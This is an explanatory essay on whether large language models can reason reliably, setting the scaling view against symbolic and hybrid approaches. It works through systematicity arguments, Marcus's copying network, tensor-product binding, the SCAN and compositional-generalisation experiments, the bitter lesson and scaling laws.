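# Can large language models reason reliably? The dispute between deep-learning and symbolic or hybrid AI researchers

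## What exactly do the two sides disagree about?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. These models now write software and solve olympiad mathematics problems, tasks that seem to require reasoning. They learned to do this from data and practice, not from rules of logic written by programmers.

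Some AI researchers expect neural networks to reason dependably if they learn from enough data with enough computation. Others think dependable reasoning also needs other kinds of components. Many of them look to symbolic AI, the older tradition of systems that apply explicit rules to symbols, such as logic programs and planners. They usually propose a hybrid (or neurosymbolic) system, which combines neural networks with symbolic components. Hardly anyone wants to return to purely symbolic systems.

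The dispute involves several questions and more than two camps, though people often describe it as two camps disagreeing over a single question. Knowing what each kind of AI system does helps to tell them apart.

### From text to answer

To train a large language model, software first cuts a vast collection of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm then computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the network's probabilities reflect the patterns of written language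 and, to some degree, those of written argument. Nearly all LLMs use a design called the transformer, in which each layer combines information about a token with information about the tokens before it.

To answer a question, the trained network takes the question as its text and computes a probability for each possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network runs again. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) writes the probability computation as a single function, p(xₜ | xₜ₋L, …, xₜ₋₁), which gives the probability of each possible next token given the last L tokens, where L is the most tokens the model can take in at once. The network applies this same function to the updated text at every step.

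An LLM can use the text it generates as scratch paper, and researchers call the intermediate text it writes before its final answer a chain of thought. At first, users got one by adding an instruction such as "think step by step", which could raise performance a good deal, according to François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. A reasoning model is an LLM with special training in writing chains of thought. This training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of supplying text to imitate. The model attempts many problems, a checking procedure scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes chains like the successful ones more likely.

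OpenAI released o1, an early and influential reasoning model, in September 2024. According to Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, OpenAI used formal checks to score the model's training chains in code and mathematics, where a program can verify correctness, and relied on human preferences elsewhere. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) says reasoning chains contain hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks, and treats the end of each step as a point where the model either continues or concludes. A reasoning model still produces these chains by predicting one token at a time.

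### One puzzle, two methods

Knoop and Chollet discuss a riddle that shows the contrast well. Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. If Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, regardless of how many brothers she has.

A symbolic program needs facts and a rule. A programmer enters six people, Alice, Beth, Cara, Dan, Ed and Finn, records that all six have the same parents, and marks Alice, Beth and Cara as female. The rule is:

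*X is a sister of Y if X is female, X and Y have the same parents, and X is not Y.*

X and Y are placeholders. To find Dan's sisters, the program sets Y to Dan and tries each person as X. Alice, Beth and Cara meet every condition, while Dan, Ed and Finn fail the first, so the count is three. When Y is Alice instead, Alice fails the last condition as X, which leaves two sisters, as the riddle requires. Assigning values to placeholders in this way is called variable binding, and it lets one rule apply to any value, including new ones. The program handles a family of forty as correctly as a family of six. With a second rule, for "mother", it can find the sisters of someone's mother, although nobody wrote a rule for aunts. This is an example of compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts.

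The guarantee covers only what the programmer put in. The riddle never states that Alice is a girl. Readers infer it from her name, and here the programmer inferred it for the program. Without that fact, the program would answer "two" every time.

An LLM works on the riddle as written. Its training text contained plenty of evidence that Alice is a girl's name and of what brothers and sisters are. If it has to give a number immediately, it must rank the right digit highest in a single pass, even though the words "two sisters" in the question suggest a wrong answer. With a chain of thought, it may first write that Alice has two sisters, then that her brothers have those same sisters and Alice besides, which makes "three" by far the most likely continuation. Nobody programmed the sister rule into this process, and it takes experiments to find out whether training has produced something equivalent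 inside the network. Knoop and Chollet reported in 2024 that the LLMs of that time solved the riddle for common numbers of siblings but failed on unusual ones, as one would expect of models that had stored answers without the rule.

### What would count as reasoning

Højer surveyed dictionary-style definitions of reasoning and found that most come down to thinking about something in a logical and systematic way. These are little help here because they leave open whether what happens inside a transformer is "thinking" at all. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, define reasoning more simply as chaining a series of inference steps to derive a conclusion. Two further requirements make this definition testable. Each step must be valid, meaning that it follows from what came before, which rules out lucky guesses. The procedure must also carry over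 to new cases, which rules out memorised answers. This defines reasoning by what it must achieve and allows any mechanism that achieves it.

Højer proposes a way to measure it. If a question is changed without affecting its logic, for example by renaming Alice or giving the family eight brothers instead of three, the model's probabilities for the next token should change by no more than a small amount, ε. For every pair of premise and conclusion that a given rule of inference connects, the model should also give the correct conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a perfect reasoner about families, both ε and δ would be zero.

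The test is demanding because surface similarity is a poor guide to whether two questions have the same answer. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) describes pattern recognition as resting on the idea that similar inputs should yield similar outputs. But "How many sisters does Alice have?" looks very similar to the original question and has a different answer, while the version with new names and eight brothers has the same answer despite looking less similar.

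Højer nonetheless declines to call what LLMs do reasoning, and prefers "inference" in the statistician's sense. One reason is that training rewards a match with the data and does not enforce logical consistency. This is a good reason to expect failures, but it cannot show that they must occur, since *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* reports that stepwise reasoning can emerge from next-token training when the training data has a suitable structure. The other reason is that an LLM is a Markov process, meaning that its next state depends only on its present state (here, the last L tokens). This argument is weaker, because any computer with a finite memory moves from state to state in the same way, including one that runs the sister rule.

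So two researchers could agree on the exact values of ε and δ for a model and still disagree about whether it reasons. Højer accepts this, remarking that such measurements would show only how stable the model's outputs are. But someone deciding whether to trust the model with a proof or a medical dosage wants to know how stable its outputs are, and saying that it "reasons" adds no information about that.

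### Four claims that people run together

Under the heading "can AI reason?", people argue about at least four different claims:

- Current models can reason on some problems.
- They do so reliably.
- Neural networks need explicit symbolic parts in order to reason reliably.
- Scaling the present approach will lead to general intelligence.

A modest number of good examples, on problems the model cannot have memorised, is enough to show that models reason on some problems. Even firm critics of LLMs may accept this. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, regards LLMs as a dead end. In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to him that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton did not dispute the achievement, but answered that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions differs from learning how the physical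 world behaves.

Reliability means succeeding consistently, even when conditions change slightly, with failures that are predictable and limited in harm. Good examples do not establish this. A model that answers 98 out of 100 family riddles correctly can evidently solve family riddles, but at the same error rate it would get about twenty of a thousand inheritance cases wrong. If those twenty look like the others, nobody knows which ones to check. Stanford Law School's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs* describes models of this sort, which can solve hard mathematics but then fail at trivial logic.

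A researcher can accept that diagnosis and still deny that fixing the problem requires symbols, since more training or a different kind of network might work as well. A researcher can also believe that some AI systems have become reliable because of their symbolic parts. The second view depends largely on what counts as part of the model, because LLMs now seldom run on their own. Surrounding software, which engineers often call a harness or scaffold, gives them tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system AVO raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover, from a baseline of 30% to 100%.

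A system described by Frieder (2026) in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* shows how hard it can be to decide whether learning or symbolic computation deserves credit for a result. It scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another. Frieder's agents, all driven by an LLM, write programs that might perform the transformation, run them, and revise them. The LLM is a neural network, but the programs it writes are executed exactly by an ordinary interpreter. An advocate of hybrids can therefore cite the interpreter, and an advocate of learning can cite the network, without misdescribing the system. Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the score.

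The claim about scaling is the most ambitious of the four and the least well defined. Scaling means improving a model by increasing its size, its data, or the computation it uses in training or while answering. "General intelligence" has no agreed meaning. Knoop and Chollet observe that the case for reaching it by scaling assumes a definition based on skill at tasks, whereas they define it as the ability to learn new skills efficiently. On their definition, a model could reason reliably throughout mathematics and still lack general intelligence.

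### Where the main figures stand

The companies that build the largest LLMs have mostly tried to improve them by scaling them up. Knoop and Chollet wrote in 2024 that most of the industry expected this approach to keep improving until it reached general intelligence. Patel gives a more recent version of the argument, in which human text supplies a model with reasonable ways to approach a problem and reinforcement learning then builds on them through practice. Supporters of scaling often cite Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation have outperformed methods that build in human knowledge.

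Sutton opposes scaling LLMs, although its supporters cite him. He told Patel that LLMs learn what a person would say, not what will happen, and he sees their dependence on human text as another way of building human knowledge into AI. His essay's argument applies to hand-written rules too, so he opposes both approaches. He wants agents that have goals and learn continually from the results of their own actions.

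Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, also rejects LLMs as the route to human-level intelligence, but he does not turn to symbols instead. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that present models are useful, but answered "Absolutely no" when asked whether they will lead to human-level intelligence. He wants machines to learn a world model, an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and changes. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that such a system can plan because it predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. It would train on video and other sensory data, and LeCun's company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to pursue the idea.

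Chollet's remedy is program search. Knoop and Chollet describe an LLM as a store of small memorised programs, from which the prompt retrieves one or more. For an unfamiliar task, they want the machine to build a new program from elementary operations, test it on the given examples, and keep it if it reproduces them. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so a neural network should guide the search. Ryan Greenblatt built a rough version in 2024 by having GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle in the original ARC-AGI set, and his system scored 43%.

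Chollet's diagnosis of LLMs has held up less well than his remedy. He argued in 2024 that they fail on anything sufficiently unfamiliar, however simple. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on games designed to be unfamiliar, using standard software that let it carry forward its own notes. There may still be a limit to how much novelty LLMs can handle, but it is not where he placed it.

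Advocates of hybrids also disagree among themselves. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of scaling, proposes using neural networks for pattern recognition and classical AI techniques for planning and reasoning. He also contends, in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), that the leading companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while crediting scale. Artur d'Avila Garcez, one of the researchers behind the RAIL principles, uses a broader definition of neurosymbolic AI. Chiatti and colleagues place systems on a spectrum from wholly implicit to wholly formal reasoning, and count an LLM that calls a Python interpreter as neurosymbolic. Such a broad definition makes it easier to claim that hybrids have already won, but it also makes the claim less informative.

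Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, makes the narrowest proposal. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that LLMs cannot plan or check their own work unaided, but are valuable as sources of approximate knowledge. It proposes pairing the LLM with verifiers, which are programs or models that check whether a proposed answer is correct. If an answer fails the check, the LLM tries again. The strictest verifiers are proof checkers such as Lean, which accept a mathematical proof only if every formal step is valid. The LLM can also help to write the problem description that the verifier uses. For Alice's family, the LLM would turn the riddle into facts, and the sister rule would then test its answer. If the LLM omitted the fact that Alice is a girl, the verifier would approve the wrong answer, "two".

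## Why would a neural network need symbols?

The case that Marcus and others make for hybrid systems is older than LLMs. Cognitive scientists developed it in debates about the human mind, beginning with a bold claim about what intelligence requires.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), defined a physical symbol system as a machine that creates, modifies, copies and destroys expressions, which are arrangements of symbols. The symbols are physical patterns. An expression can stand for an object, or for a process that the machine then carries out. Ordinary computers come close to this description. Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" meant that a large enough symbol system could, with the right organisation, be generally intelligent. "Necessary"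 meant that anything generally intelligent would prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They offered this as an empirical claim, like the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells, and accepted that it could be false.

The hypothesis allows for an intelligent neural network but predicts that it would use symbols internally. In 1988, two cognitive scientists gave a reason to expect this.

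### The argument from systematicity

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Deep learning descends from the same idea. They argued from the fact that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thought brings with it the ability to think related ones.

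Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know how to report that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, because each entry in a phrase book is independent of the rest. A native speaker who can say either sentence can always say the other.

If sentences and thoughts have parts, systematicity is easy to explain. A noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make an English sentence. "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, so anyone who has mastered this pattern can form "John loves the girl", "The girl loves John" and even "John loves John". In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, one unit might stand for the whole thought that John loves the girl and another for the thought that the girl loves John, and a network could contain the first unit without the second. Breaking the thoughts into features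 does not help if the features are "John as lover" and "John as loved", because these are also two unrelated units.

The same argument applies to inference, where it bears most directly on reliable reasoning. "John and Mary went to the store" implies that John went to the store, and adding more shoppers to the list does not change that. A system that applies a rule to the form of the sentence will handle every list alike. A network without such a rule could draw the conclusion from lists of two and four people but fail with three.

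Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed that someone could wire a network to be systematic. They objected that this would not explain why minds are systematic, since nothing about networks in general makes them so, and the only mechanism known to do that was a symbol system. A network might implement a symbol system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program, but then the explanation would lie in the symbols. The philosophical paper *Systematicity redux* describes this as a dilemma for connectionism. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it fails as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing symbols, it is not an alternative to a symbolic theory.

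Only half of this dilemma matters for AI, because an engineer can accept a network that implements symbols as long as it works. The worry is that if nothing enforces systematicity, a network's abilities may have gaps in arbitrary places. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) notes that critics have also long disputed the premise about people, arguing that humans are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed. Experiments described below partly support these critics.

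### The digit that was always zero

Whether training can make a network systematic is something one can test. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism*, argued that the networks then popular could not learn to extend a universal rule beyond the space of their training examples. His simplest illustration appears in *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*. The network sees four examples and then a test:

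| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 | ? |

People answer 1111, but Marcus's network generally answered 1110. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a few hidden units between them.

The reason lies in back-propagation, the standard method for working out how to change each connection so as to reduce the network's error. The change to the connection from unit i to unit j is

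Δw = η · δⱼ · aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activity of the sending unit, δⱼ is the error signal at the receiving unit and η is a small constant. In training, the last input digit is always 0. So aᵢ is 0 for every connection leaving that input unit, and those connections never change from their initial random values. The last output digit should also always be 0, so its error signal only ever pushes the output towards 0.

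Meanwhile, the other three output units are learning to copy. But what they learn is stored in their own incoming connections, and the formula for updating the fourth unit's connections doesn't include the other units' target outputs. Although the output units share the hidden units, each has to learn separately how to use the hidden units' activity. Marcus calls this training independence.

He stresses that the algorithm has no flaw. The last digit is always 0 in the training data, so 1110 fits the evidence as well as 1111 does. People assume that all four digits follow the same rule, but this network has no equivalent of that assumption.

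Marcus tested whether the fourth unit simply needed practice with 1s. He used a network with an extra input that switched it between copying a number and inverting it, so that 1110 became 0001. He trained it to invert all sixteen four-digit numbers, which gave the fourth unit plenty of experience with both digits, and then to copy only numbers ending in 0. It still failed to copy 1111, because the copying rule did not transfer from one unit to another.

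Variable binding would supply what is missing. A system that represents the rule as f(x) = x can put 1111 in place of x and read off the answer, and it makes no difference whether 1111 is familiar. Marcus lists five things such a system needs:

- a way to distinguish variables from their values
- a way to represent relationships between variables
- a way to bind a particular value to a variable
- a way to apply an operation to any value whatever
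- a way to extract such relationships from examples

The program that found Dan's sisters has the first four. It lacks the fifth, since a programmer had to write the sister rule.

Marcus thinks people have all five from early on. He and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of "sentences" such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then tested them on new syllables. The infants looked longer at the source of the sound for sentences that broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than for sentences that followed it ("wo fe wo"). They had evidently picked up something abstract, although looking times cannot be used to tell whether the mechanism involved variables.

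A single connection with weight 1 copies any number sent through it, including numbers it has never carried, and Marcus points out that a network with only one unit per variable must generalise in this way. His argument applies to networks in which several units encode one variable and each learns separately. Transformers partly avoid this problem because they apply the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying the first digit can carry over to the fourth. This does not help with a word or symbol that rarely appeared in training, which is the case that later experiments explored.

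### Storing who did what in a grid of numbers

Connectionists had meanwhile disputed Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of what networks can represent. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that many connectionists had tried to build structured representations, so it was wrong to assume they avoided them. Paul Smolensky published the most influential proposal the same year. It represents a role in a sentence, such as "agent" (the one who acts), as one list of numbers, and the filler of that role, such as John, as another. Multiplying the two lists binds the filler to the role.

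In Marcus's example, John is 110 and agent is 011. Multiplying every digit of one by every digit of the other gives a grid, called a tensor product:

| | agent: 0 | agent: 1 | agent: 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **John: 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **John: 1** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **John: 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We find the agent by multiplying each row by the agent list, digit by digit, and adding up the products in each row. The first row gives 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 2, the second also gives 2, and the third gives 0. The result, 220, is John's list doubled. In general, for a filler f and role r, the calculation returns f multiplied by r·r, the dot product of the role with itself. Here r·r is 2, so dividing by 2 recovers John's list exactly.

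One grid can hold a whole sentence. Let Mary be 101 and let the role of patient (the one acted upon) be 100. Binding Mary to patient gives a second grid, with rows 100, 000 and 100. Adding it to the first gives a grid with rows 111, 011 and 100, which represents "John loves Mary", leaving aside the verb. Multiplying this grid by the agent list still yields 220, or John, and multiplying it by the patient list yields 101, or Mary. The two bindings do not interfere because the role lists are orthogonal, meaning that their product is zero. "Mary loves John" uses the same four lists and the same operations but produces a different grid, with rows 111, 100 and 011. So a network that can store one of these thoughts in this way can store the other.

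This shows that networks can represent structure using only multiplication and addition. It doesn't show that they learn to, because here a person chose the lists and the operations. Marcus adds that a tensor product only records a binding, and that applying a rule to the contents takes further machinery. There is now some evidence that training can produce similar structure without a person designing it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports approximate tensor products in a wide range of trained networks. It rejects both sides of the old dispute, arguing that symbols are central to these networks but that the networks implement symbol systems only approximately.

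### Teaching a network to jump

For a long time the systematicity debate ran mostly on thought experiments and small simulations. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, gave it a standard test. Their dataset, SCAN, contains 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP. They tested 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and were then the dominant design for machine translation. The best results depended enormously on which commands they kept out of training:

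| Commands used for testing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which training showed only by itself | 90.3% |
| Commands that need longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", which training showed only by itself | 1.2% |

In a further experiment, a network trained on only 4% of the commands still got about 93% of the rest right. But the parts of a randomly chosen command nearly always appear in the training examples, so a network can succeed by recombining familiar pieces.

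The networks could not work out "jump twice", however. Their training included "jump" on its own, along with "run", "run twice", "walk twice" and similar commands, which would be enough for anyone who understood "twice". Lake and Baroni looked at the internal representations and found that "run" was close to "look" and "walk", with similarities of 0.73 and 0.65 on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The command nearest to "jump" was "run", with a similarity of only 0.15. The network had not learned to represent "jump" as the same kind of command as "run", so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice". "Turn left" did not have this problem because its action also occurs in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left".

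Lake and Baroni then added some combinations containing "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining combinations rose to 38.3% with 8 of them, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. A system that had found the rule would have gone straight to 100%. Even in the successful tests with "turn left", one network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted just this kind of gap.

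*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) finds the failures unsurprising, because standard methods assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and here they did not. A person also already knows that "jump" is a verb like "walk", while the network had only SCAN to learn from. Lake and Baroni partly anticipated this, replying that the training and test examples look much alike once described by rules, such as "translate x twice as the translation of x, repeated", and that they wanted to test the ability to extract these rules.

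*Memorize or generalize?* (2018) bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that a network would be systematic only by accident. It looked for ordinary recurrent networks that would find a compositional solution without special design. Some succeeded, but whether a network did depended on seemingly minor random factors, such as the order of the tasks.

### Training for systematicity

Six years after SCAN, the same two researchers reported that they had met the challenge. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used a standard transformer but trained it differently, on many short episodes that each had their own randomly generated grammar. In each episode, the network received some study examples and a new instruction to carry out. A word's meaning could change between episodes, so storing it in the network's weights didn't help. The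 network could succeed only by working out each word's meaning from the examples and combining it with the others, in effect treating words as placeholders whose values came from the study examples.

They compared the network with 25 people, who saw 14 examples of nonsense instructions translated into coloured circles and then had to translate 10 new ones. People fell well short of perfect systematicity, giving the answer that the rules dictated 80.7% of the time, or 72.5% when the answer was longer than any in the examples. The most systematic of the trained networks scored 82.4% and 77.8% when its answers were sampled at random from its probabilities, and 100% when it gave its most probable answer. The network behaved like people partly because Lake and Baroni had included human-like mistakes in its training. On SCAN's "jump" test, and on similar tests in another benchmark, their method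 brought errors below 1%.

Those benchmarks tested new words but not new sentence structures. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, re-examined the model and found that it struggles with rules even slightly different from those in its training. The limit is evidently not absolute, since Lake and Baroni had reported that their best network could infer some rules it had not met before. Still, their network seems to have learned to bind new words within a family of grammars, which is much less than learning to follow any rule. Goodale and Mascarenhas therefore consider the challenge unmet.

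### Does scale alone produce it?

Nobody trains LLMs mainly on episodes like these. Developers have relied much more on size and data, and early studies gave little reason to think that this would improve compositional generalisation. *-CFQ* (2020) found that such generalisation remained difficult at every training-set size, although more data kept helping. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), Qiu and colleagues found in 2022 that larger language models gained little or nothing on such tasks from fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Larger models did improve when the examples were in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

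The most informative positive result comes from a more recent paper, *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025). The researchers used plain multilayer networks, the same broad family as Marcus's, with no special provision for structure. They built artificial tasks from modules, each a grid of weights. Each task adds together the grids of a few modules to define a calculation that the network must learn to reproduce. Choosing three modules out of sixteen gives 560 combinations, before counting the different strengths at which they can be mixed. The researchers trained networks on some combinations and tested them on the rest.

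With enough training tasks and a large enough network, performance on the unseen combinations was nearly perfect. The researchers described the tasks to the network in six ways, including verbal instructions and worked examples, and the score (R², where 1 is perfect) was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all of them. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

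They proved a theorem that suggests why. To handle every combination of M modules to within an error of ε, a network needs a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M + 1/√ε, so doubling the number of modules at most roughly doubles the network. Memorising every combination separately would take exponentially more capacity. If training tends to favour simple solutions, as earlier work suggests it often does, then with enough combinations the systematic solution becomes the easy one to find. This is the best answer so far to Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that a neural network would be systematic only by accident, since it gives a reason, other than luck or deliberate wiring, why an ordinary network might become systematic. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but whether training must find it is an open question.

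The results also depended on what the training data covered. Networks generally failed on combinations involving a module that was missing from training, and did noticeably worse if some modules were rare. They also failed if one group of modules never appeared together with the others. Redhardt and colleagues showed that the training data are then consistent with several families of tasks, so no learner could tell from the data alone which was right. They first called their paper *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, but later changed "leads" to "can lead", which is more accurate. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) reached a similar conclusion for images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*. They varied the amount of data, the diversity of concepts and the coverage of combinations, and found that diversity rather than quantity drove generalisation.

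These findings fit the older failures surprisingly well. In training, SCAN never combined "jump" with anything else, and the last digit in Marcus's example was never 1, so more data of the same kind would not have helped either network. Marcus was right about what such networks do outside their training space. But a modest sample of combinations can bring a vast number of others inside that space, and he had much less reason to expect that in 1998 than researchers do now.

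It is less certain how far this carries over to large models. Redhardt and colleagues tested image generators on prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of prompt whose separate ingredients a simple decoder could identify from the generators' internal activity, which suggests that something similar happens outside artificial tasks. Yet the same paper cites many studies in which large models do worse on new combinations than on familiar ones, and in which the gap does not shrink as models get larger. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* describes the gap between networks and people as smaller than ever, but notes that small changes to the input can still alter a network's behaviour unexpectedly.

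A programmer can read the sister rule and see that it works for any family. To be as sure of a trained network, they would have to know which combinations of modules its training covered. Redhardt and colleagues could know this because they had made the modules themselves, but nobody knows what the modules are in text from the internet.

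## Why do others expect learning and scale to be enough?

People who expect scaling to produce dependable reasoning base their confidence mostly on AI's track record. Like their critics, they do not claim to know what a network learns from the internet.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument from that record. Sutton bases it on four observations about the history of AI:

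1. Researchers have often built human knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from scaling up computation through search and learning.

His explanation is that the cost of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Building in knowledge by hand makes sense for someone with a fixed amount of computation, but nobody's amount stays fixed for long.

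The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

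The chess example does not count against symbols, however, because chess programs are symbolic AI. They represent the board explicitly, apply the rules to generate legal moves, and look ahead through the resulting positions. IBM's Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, also judged positions with a formula that its makers had tuned with help from grandmasters. The approach that lost out in chess relied on human strategy instead of deeper search. Someone who wants a neural network to guide a symbolic search, as Chollet does, can accept Sutton's four observations without changing their mind.

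Another difficulty is that Sutton warns against building in too much knowledge without saying how much is too much. In his example from computer vision, he allows that modern networks keep convolution, which applies the same small filter to every part of an image. Convolution builds in the knowledge that a cat is still a cat when it moves across the picture. A week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in *A Better Lesson* that the essay suited a preference among newcomers for massive computing power over specialised designs. But convolution is a specialised design, and it scaled very well.

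Sutton told Patel in 2025 that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and might not hold for the next 70 years. He was also unsure whether LLMs are an example of it, since they use enormous computation but depend on a limited supply of human text. Patel suggested starting with an LLM and then letting it learn from experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge is always possible in principle, but that in practice researchers become attached to it and lose to people using more scalable methods.

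He also claims that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its error, will find a solution to the training problems, but that nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well. When networks do generalise, he credits researchers for tinkering until they got that result. The experiments by Redhardt and her colleagues count somewhat against this, since their plain networks became systematic once the training tasks were numerous and varied enough.

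### What the scaling laws predict

Sutton's essay gives no figure for how much improvement a given amount of computation buys. Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured this for language models in 2020. As Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, summarises their result, a model's loss falls as a power of its size, its data and its computation, over seven orders of magnitude. The loss is the average of the penalty −log p from training, measured on text the model has not seen. For model size, the formula is

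L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N₀ is a constant fitted to the measurements. It holds when data and computation are not in short supply. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a cut of 5%.

A model with a loss of 2.0, measured in natural logarithms, typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^−2, or 13.5%. Doubling the model's size lowers the loss to 1.9 and raises that probability to 15%. Halving the loss to 1.0 would take a model about 9,000 times larger. The gains are expensive, but a company can predict them before spending the money, which is rare in research. Hoffmann and colleagues refined the scaling laws in 2022 by showing that model size and training data should grow together, and that many large models had been trained on too little text.

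A model's loss can fall a great deal because it learns more facts and phrases, even if its reasoning does not improve. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and that the model gives the right token a probability of 50% in those places. Perfect reasoning would then reduce a loss of 2.0 by only 0.035%, less than a hundredth of the reduction from doubling the model's size.

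Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the best-known reply, which is that predicting the murderer's name on the last page of a detective novel requires following the plot. Once a model has learned the easier patterns, the remaining gains must come from harder ones, including reasoning. This is a good reason to expect reasoning to improve eventually, but the formula can't be used to predict when.

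Test scores are also a poor guide to how suddenly reasoning improves. Anderson recounts a dispute in which Wei and colleagues reported abilities that appeared abruptly once models reached a certain size, while Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the choice of measure created the jump. Steady improvement on individual steps can look like a sudden improvement in final answers. If a problem has ten steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of the problems, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time solves about 60%.

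Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, directly measured how model size affects reasoning. They gave five models from one family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, problems of adjustable length, such as adding up a list of n numbers. Each model's chance of a correct answer fell towards a floor roughly in proportion to e^(−n/ν), where ν indicates how long a list the model can typically handle. On addition, ν rose from about 26 numbers in the smallest model to about 364 in the largest, and doubling the parameters multiplied it by about 1.6. Even the larger models failed more often as the lists grew, although the method for adding a long list is the same as for a short one. These models are small by the standards of 2026, so the shape of the curve matters more than the specific values.

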